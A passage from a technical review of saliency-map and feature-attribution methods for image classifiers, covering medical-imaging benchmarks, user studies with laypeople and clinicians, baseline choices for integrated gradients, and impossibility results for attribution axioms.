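For collapsed lungs, the fixed map scored 0.142, and Grad-CAM's score was not significantly different. For pneumonia, the fixed map scored 0.465 and beat seven of the eight saliency methods. Only XRAI beat it, with 0.519. XRAI builds on integrated gradients by adding whole regions at a time. Pneumonia tends to appear in similar places in different patients, so a method can do fairly well by highlighting those places.

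For pneumonia, SmoothGrad's maps matched the radiologists' boxes better when the network had random weights than when it was trained.

### A second network, a different map

Arun and colleagues also checked whether the maps changed when they randomised the network's weights, and whether two separately trained networks gave similar maps. They call this similarity repeatability if the networks have the same design, and reproducibility if the designs differ. The table shows on which of the two datasets each method passed.

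| Method | Better than the fixed map | Changed with random weights | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |
| Plain gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
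| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The method that located disease best, XRAI, failed the randomisation test on both datasets. Guided backpropagation passed, although its maps had barely changed in Adebayo and colleagues' original tests on photographs. The pass mark may explain the difference. Arun and colleagues required the trained and randomised networks' maps to be less alike than maps of two different X-rays. Chest X-rays have much the same layout, so maps of two patients may be similar too, which would make the test easy to pass. On heart tracings, *Signal or noise?* reports that guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient responded more slowly to randomisation than other methods, and that their maps still correlated somewhat with the originals after full randomisation.

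The threshold for repeatability was an SSIM of 0.5. On collapsed lungs, the average SSIM between maps from two networks of the same design ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. Two separately trained U-Nets, which learn to draw the outline directly, reached 0.976. That comparison probably overstates the U-Nets' advantage, because a collapsed lung covers little of the picture and SSIM tends to be higher for maps that are mostly blank.

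Low repeatability is a practical problem, because the highlights could move when a hospital updates its software, even if the diagnoses stay the same. Low repeatability is weaker as evidence that the maps are wrong, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. High repeatability doesn't show that maps are faithful either, since the fixed map would be perfectly repeatable.

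### Maps as a substitute for outlines

Arun and colleagues recommend training a network specifically to locate disease when that is the goal. Their U-Net scored 0.404 at locating collapsed lungs, against 0.224 for the best saliency method, and a detection network scored 0.596 on pneumonia, against 0.519 for the best saliency method. Such networks are expensive to train because radiologists have to draw the outlines or boxes they learn from, while a heatmap needs only a network trained on diagnoses.

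Engineers take the same shortcut when they use heatmaps as rough outlines to train other networks, a practice called weakly supervised segmentation. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025), argue that the maps are a poor substitute, since a classifier may need only a bird's belly to name the bird. They found that Grad-CAM typically covered only 50% to 60% of the object in everyday photographs. (Their table also lists an average IoU of 0.70 for Grad-CAM on the same collection, which is hard to square with that coverage, because IoU can't exceed coverage when both use the same outline.)

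Grad-CAM and LIME also highlighted different areas of the same photographs when applied to the same network, and the overlap was often below 0.4. Somani and Prasad treat agreement between methods as a sign of stability, but not of correctness. Disagreement alone doesn't show which map is wrong, and a user who sees only one map won't know that another method would have marked a different area.

Combining several methods' maps and passing the result to SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation network, gave outlines with an average IoU of 78.4%, close to the 79.4% achieved by a network trained on hand-drawn outlines. Somani and Prasad credit this mostly to SAM2, which corrected and extended the highlighted regions.

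### Can people learn to predict the network?

A map that misses part of an object may still teach people how a network works. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without maps. Selvaraju and colleagues had asked workers which network seemed more reliable. In the newer test, each prediction is either right or wrong, so a map that merely looks convincing gives no advantage.

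There were three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf:** the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves:** the network distinguished two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by the shape of the leaf.
- **Foxes:** the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of its answers in the test were wrong.

The scores below are the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of a group that saw no maps. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

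| Map shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves. By the last session, participants who had seen its maps predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen none. This is good evidence that a coarse map can reveal a network's reliance on the background. The last row rules out that just any heatmap would help by making people pay more attention.

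None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that learning which part of the picture the network relied on, such as the ears, is little use if both kinds of fox have similar ears. They found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, the network's mistakes may have followed no rule simple enough to learn from fifteen pictures.

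They also compared the results with deletion scores and found that methods with better scores were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. Given the problems with removal tests, this may mean that the deletion score is a poor measure of faithfulness, rather than that faithfulness doesn't help people. Either way, a developer can't use a good deletion score to predict whether a map will help anyone.

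### Can people spot the network's mistakes?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied a situation closer to a doctor's, in which people decide whether to believe a prediction after seeing it with an explanation. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, covering Grad-CAM and three networks designed to produce their own explanations. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

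In one task, participants saw one prediction at a time. With Grad-CAM maps for bird species, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With maps for ImageNet pictures, they accepted 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones. Participants also accepted most wrong predictions when they saw the other explanations.

Kim and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, encouraged by the explanations. No group judged the predictions without an explanation, so the study can't separate the effect of the maps from a general willingness to trust a computer. It does show that the maps gave people little help in telling right predictions from wrong ones.

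In the other task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |

The maps helped people identify the right bird when the network had identified it correctly, but were almost useless when it had not. When the network was wrong, participants asked to identify the bird it had chosen succeeded 53.6% of the time. The maps were therefore more useful for working out the network's prediction than for judging whether it was right. Showing what the network predicted is arguably all a faithful map should do, but a doctor who wants a second opinion needs to judge whether the prediction is right.

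Participants still liked having explanations. They would switch to a network without explanations only if it were more accurate, by 6.2% on average for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones. Their confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the Grad-CAM map located the object.

### Studies with clinicians

Radiologists, unlike online workers, can compare a highlight with what they see in the scan. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. They excluded 90 other papers after reading them in full because no health professional had judged the explanations.

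Ud Din and colleagues conclude that heatmaps and other attributions often improve clinicians' opinions of a system. It is less clear whether these attributions improve decisions or affect automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. In several studies, explanations that showed similar cases or named medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and objective measures. Ud Din and colleagues describe the evidence as methodologically fragile.

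*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a very large benefit from Grad-CAM. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they needed about 25% less time. At those rates, each reader would go from about 30 mistakes to about one.

The radiologists had already seen every image once before the maps appeared, which is a serious weakness. A highlight on a nodule also shows that the network found something there, so the benefit may come from the network's prediction rather than the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and this study had three.

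To measure what a saliency map adds, researchers have to compare a prediction shown with the map to the same prediction shown alone. Arun and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Rory Sayres and co-workers that made this comparison for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Adding maps to the predictions did not improve clinicians' readings.

In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, radiologists learned that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused beyond the edges of the tumour. The maps did tend to miss key features when the network was wrong. But a map can also have a stray highlight when the prediction is correct, so a doctor who follows this rule will sometimes distrust a correct prediction. A hospital should count how often that happens before teaching the rule. The study compared radiologists with and without the whole system, so it can't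 show whether the maps themselves helped.

### Using maps in medicine

Saporta and colleagues accept that heatmaps have helped researchers develop and understand networks, but consider them too unreliable to validate individual clinical decisions. The results with huskies and wolves are consistent with this distinction. A developer can look for a pattern across many maps and then test it, while a doctor has only the map for the patient being treated.

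*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends two checks before clinicians trust a map: whether changing the highlighted tissue changes the prediction, and whether the highlight makes sense to a pathologist. The first check has the same weakness as other removal tests. Covering tissue with a patch of solid colour produces an image unlike any real slide, and the prediction may change for that reason alone.

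The review also warns that gradient-based maps vary with the scanner, the stain and the hospital, and that their signal is "correlational rather than causal". The second point is too strong, since a gradient does measure the effect of a change on the network's output, though only a very small change.

A developer can also train a model to produce misleading maps without losing accuracy, so sensible-looking heatmaps are weak evidence for a regulator deciding whether to approve a product.

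Opinion is divided on whether a medical system needs explanations. The pathology review cites a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that considered AI tools for measuring signs of cancer. The panel classed explainability only as recommended, but sound reference diagnoses, good performance and evidence that a tool works on new patients as essential. The review takes the middle position that explanations are not always necessary but contribute strongly to trust. The experiments with users give some reason to worry about that trust, because people who saw explanations also believed most of the wrong predictions.

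## Does satisfying axioms make a map trustworthy?

Critics often complain that nobody derived Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM from stated requirements, but a method with proven properties can still do poorly in tests. Integrated gradients satisfies every axiom on the 2017 list, yet it had mixed results when researchers randomised the weights and poor ones when they retrained networks after removing pixels. This is partly because the axioms leave many choices open, including the choice of baseline.

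### One picture, four baselines

Suppose a picture of a crow on snow has only two pixels, with brightnesses x₁ and x₂. The crow's pixel is black (x₁ = 0) and the snow's is white (x₂ = 1). A made-up network scores "crow" by the contrast between them, S = x₂ − x₁, which is 1 here. The table shows the integrated gradients for four baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Crow pixel | Snow pixel | Total |
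|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite of the picture (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All the axioms hold in every row. The first three baselines also follow Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to pick one with a score near zero, but the crow's share of the credit still ranges from none to all of it. Each answer is correct for its own baseline. With a black baseline, the attributions explain how the picture differs from a black image, and a black crow doesn't differ from that image, so it gets no credit.

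The same thing happens with photographs. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, used a black baseline with the ImageNet classifier Inception V4, and the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour leaves out pixels of that colour in the same way. In their medical example, if a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is also 0, blood sugar gets no credit for a prediction of danger, although that level would be fatal.

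Several other baselines are possible, but each has a drawback. Setting every pixel to the value farthest from its own removes the blind spot, but the resulting baseline contains an outline of the object, so it hardly represents missing information. A blurred copy of the picture gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, so the user has to average over many noisy baselines. Averaging over training pictures avoids choosing a colour, but it needs more samples, and the user still has to choose which pictures to include.

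Sturmfels and colleagues then compared the baselines on 1,000 pictures by removing the highest-ranked pixels. The baselines that used training pictures or uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so the result depends partly on whether the test and the baseline represent missing information in the same way. They did not conclude which baseline is best.

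Tan (2022) argues in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* that black and grey images are uninformative to people, but not necessarily to a network. Tan proposes searching for the input that makes the network's class probabilities as even as possible. This is reasonable, but it may not identify a single baseline. For example, if the crow network has one other class, with a constant score of 0, the probabilities are even whenever x₁ = x₂, so black, grey and white images all qualify.

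Grad-CAM has no baseline setting, but it still relies on an implicit baseline. Because it multiplies weights by activations, it treats an activation of zero as the absence of a pattern.

### Shifting the pixel values

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed how easily the baseline can change by accident. They trained a network to recognise MNIST digits with brightness running from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If m is the shift and w and b₁ are the weights and bias of a unit in the first layer, the new bias is

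b₂ = b₁ − w · m

This cancels the shift exactly, so the two networks have identical weights and make identical predictions. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the networks' saliency maps should also be identical, a requirement they call input invariance.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, but failed with a baseline of zeros. In the crow example, zero means black in the original encoding and white after the shift, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros attributes the prediction to the snow in one network and to the crow in the other.

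Kindermans and colleagues also tried shifts that varied from pixel to pixel. When they added a checkerboard, the integrated gradients maps changed with both baselines they tried. With a specially computed shift, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

The natural reply is to shift the baseline along with the picture. Tan calls a fixed baseline unfair and shows that moving the zero baseline restores the original map after a uniform shift. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) states the general principle as affine scale invariance, the axiom about changes of units. Integrated gradients satisfies it here because neither x − x′ nor the gradients along the path change when the baseline moves with the picture.

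Tan also reports that the map did not recover after a cross-shaped shift, even with a shifted baseline. But the proof covers shifts of any shape, so this result must come from some detail of the experiment and not from integrated gradients itself.

The reply shows that the formula is not at fault, but someone who accepts a software default of zero may still not know what zero means for a given network. In many networks, zero represents the average of the training data because the developers first subtracted that average from the inputs.

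Kindermans and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or Eigen-CAM, but both would pass. The first layer cancels the shift, so all later activations and gradients stay the same. Integrated gradients can fail this test, and the two heuristic methods pass it simply because they never use the pixel values directly.

### Small changes to the picture

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes to a picture that would alter the map but not the predicted label, and that people would not notice. They used 512 ImageNet pictures that the network SqueezeNet had labelled correctly, and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one case they moved the highlight from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the label stayed "trailer truck".

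Even with random noise of the same size, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true for the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. The overall shape of the maps changed much less. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack deliberately. The experiments did not include Grad-CAM.

The axioms that define integrated gradients don't rule out such jumps. Let F = max(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0), and compare two nearly identical inputs:

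| Input | Output | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.01) | 1.01 | 0 and 1.01 | 0.50 and 0.51 |
| (1.01, 1) | 1.01 | 1.01 and 0 | 0.51 and 0.50 |

Ghorbani and colleagues say that a gradient map changes between two pictures because the network's behaviour changes, not because the method is at fault. This is true of the plain gradient, which correctly describes the network at each picture. The table shows that the choice of method matters too, since the Shapley value, which satisfies most of the same axioms, explains the same function without a jump.

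### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the axioms' guarantees are not enough to answer some of the questions people most often ask, even if a user fixes the baseline and avoids unstable cases.

In their setting, a user wants to know how a network's output responds when one feature changes by up to δ from its current value. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. The user sees only the attributions and has to choose between two possible behaviours of the output, such as "rises" and "falls".

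The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also requires that at least part of the baseline lie outside the range the user is asking about, and that the possible networks include simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent.

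A single feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the current value 1, and consider four possible networks:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falls |
| max(x, 5 − 9x) | 5 | 1 | −4 | Rises |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, however the function behaves between or just beyond those points. The first three networks therefore get the same attribution, although their outputs respond differently. The first and last networks behave identically near 1 but get very different attributions. Linearity extends the construction to any number of features, because we can add such a function of one feature to any separate functions of the others.

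### What "random guessing" means

Suppose a user's rule is to answer "falls" with probability p after seeing an attribution of 1. The rule is right with probability 1 − p for the first network and p for the third, so the two success rates add up to exactly 1. A biased coin that ignores the attributions does equally well. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee more than this. In their notation, specificity is the worst success rate over all networks with one behaviour, and sensitivity is the worst over all networks with the other:

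specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't imply that users will be wrong half the time with the networks that training produces. A rule could work for nearly all of those networks and still fail for a pair like the first and third rows.

To check whether the problem goes beyond the worst case, they also consider f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that the attribution has the opposite sign to the local slope at least a quarter of the time. The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the baseline values average zero. If n = 2 and the baseline is −0.9 or 0.9 with equal probability, which meets this assumption, the sign is wrong about 31% of the time, but with a single baseline of 0.9 it is wrong only about 1% of the time.

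The experiments are more relevant to heatmaps. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image datasets. They changed individual features by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the attributions predicted which direction the output would move and whether it would respond unusually strongly. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case.

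On some tabular datasets, simpler methods such as the plain gradient did much better. On images, no method did clearly better than guessing, so the experiments don't justify replacing an axiomatic method with a simpler one when explaining an image classifier. The image test was also severe, because each feature was a single pixel, while people usually ask about whole regions.

### Questions that escape the theorem

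Complete attributions still divide the difference between the baseline's score and the picture's, as they were designed to. If the network is linear, they also show how the output responds to a change. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes, but methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity are not, because their attributions depend on a baseline that may be far from the picture.

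The other way out is to test the network directly. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can ever change the output by ε or more. If the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature, an effect of that size must occupy a stretch roughly 2ε/L wide. A user who tries n random values therefore detects it with a probability of about

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The number of network runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Pasting a whole hospital tag into other pictures, as Adebayo and colleagues did, takes far fewer runs because it tests one specific change.

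### Does it cover Grad-CAM?

The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM in general, because Grad-CAM is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues did not include it in their experiments either.

The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, but the same argument works against it in an even simpler case. Take a feature map with two positions, both with an activation of 1. One network computes its score by multiplying the activations by 3 and −1 and adding the results, while another multiplies both by 1 and adds them. Both scores are 2 and both average gradients are 1, so the two Grad-CAM maps are identical. Yet raising the second activation lowers the score in the first network and raises it in the second, so no rule that uses only the map can correctly predict the direction of the change for both networks.

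Unlike the heuristic method, the axiomatic methods HiResCAM and integrated gradients (with a baseline of zero activations) answer the question correctly here. Both give 3 and −1 for the first network and 1 and 1 for the second. The theorem doesn't rule this out because its conditions exclude these networks, which are linear in the activations.

This pair can't arise in a network with global average pooling and one final layer of weights. In such a network, a Grad-CAM map made just before the pooling shows which activations raised the score, but not how the score would respond to a change in the pixels, since that depends on all the earlier layers.

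### Competing lists of axioms

If the usual axioms leave too much open, one could add more, but researchers disagree about which to add. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy property when features can take continuous values. Adding affine scale invariance and proportionality singles out integrated gradients. Replacing proportionality with demand monotonicity singles out the version of the Shapley value that switches features between their baseline and actual values. (Both results also need minor technical conditions.)

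Demand monotonicity means that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not reduce its attribution. Integrated gradients can violate this. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ gets an attribution of 1 at the input (1, 3). If x₁ rises to 3.1, the output rises from 1 to 3, but x₁'s attribution falls to 0 because x₂ is now the smaller value. For the same change, the Shapley value raises x₁'s attribution from 0.5 to 1.5, but it violates proportionality, so neither method satisfies both lists.

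Sundararajan and Najmi also show that a method can satisfy axioms in a way that is of little use. One version of SHAP averages the model's output over the likely values of the missing features, which it estimates from the training data given the known features. The Shapley axioms hold for these averages, but not for the model itself. In their diabetes example, a linear model used only three of its ten features, but this version of SHAP also gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

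Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a quite different list. They want explanations to stay nearly the same under small amounts of noise, when one feature duplicates another, when a developer updates the network slightly, and when the data shift slightly. If Δ is the average change in the explanation, their reliability score is

1/(1 + Δ)

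They state that integrated gradients and Grad-CAM++ are partly stable under noise but break the requirements on duplicated features and on changes over time.

For Grad-CAM++, some of this may be a mismatch of definitions. The axioms define an explanation as one score per input feature, but Grad-CAM++ scores positions on a coarse grid. The duplication axiom also compares explanations before and after removing one feature from the input. This works for a table that lists a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, but a convolutional network can't accept an image with one pixel missing.

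The duplication axiom also conflicts with completeness. Suppose two identical features each contribute 1 to a score of 2. Sengupta and colleagues discard the second feature's attribution, which leaves 1, and compare this with the attribution for a single merged feature. If the merged network still outputs 2, completeness requires the merged feature's attribution to be 2, so the two values don't match. Integrated gradients would pass if the test added the two original attributions instead of discarding one.

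A map can also easily be stable without explaining anything. The fixed central disc that could do well on ADCC would score a perfect 1 here because it never changes. Sengupta and colleagues accept this limit and present their score as an addition to faithfulness tests.

Sometimes stability and faithfulness are incompatible. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means ranking every pair of features, not adding up to the score. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are nearly always equal, and two equally accurate networks each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking has to put a different pixel first for each network, so it can't be stable, which would require the same order for both. Ranking the pixels as tied would avoid the conflict, but would no longer show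 which pixel each network used.

### What the axioms are good for

Each axiom still rules out a specific error. Because HiResCAM satisfies the dummy property for activations, it highlighted nothing in the blind zone. Implementation invariance rules out a map that moves from the dog to the cat when someone rescales the weights without changing any score, as Eigen-CAM's does. Checking completeness reveals when an integral was calculated from too few points.

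Axioms also make disagreements easier to resolve. Kindermans and colleagues' objection depended on whether the baseline should move with the picture, and a short proof showed what happens if it does. The dispute over whether Grad-CAM or Eigen-CAM better resists adversarial noise was not resolved this way, because the researchers had not agreed on what a correct map should do.

Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They cite Krishna and co-workers, who found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between different methods' explanations of the same prediction. The argument fairly describes the choice between integrated gradients and the Shapley value, but it is too generous to Grad-CAM in the example with weights of 3 and −1, where the map highlights an activation that lowered the score.

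They also wrongly describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Methods that are both complete and linear exist, and the theorem limits what users can infer from their attributions.

Their practical advice is sound. They propose that authors complete a ten-item checklist and report the assumptions behind a heatmap along with the heatmap itself. They identify five choices that can affect an attribution:

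- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the baseline or other reference
- the path from the reference to the input
- how the method alters inputs, if it does
- what quantity the method passes back through the network, and by what rule

A report that uses integrated gradients should at least describe what the baseline looks like, since "zero" may mean black, grey or white. A report that uses Grad-CAM should state the layer, the score being explained and how negative values were treated. For Eigen-CAM, it should also state whether the software centred the activations and how it chose the sign.
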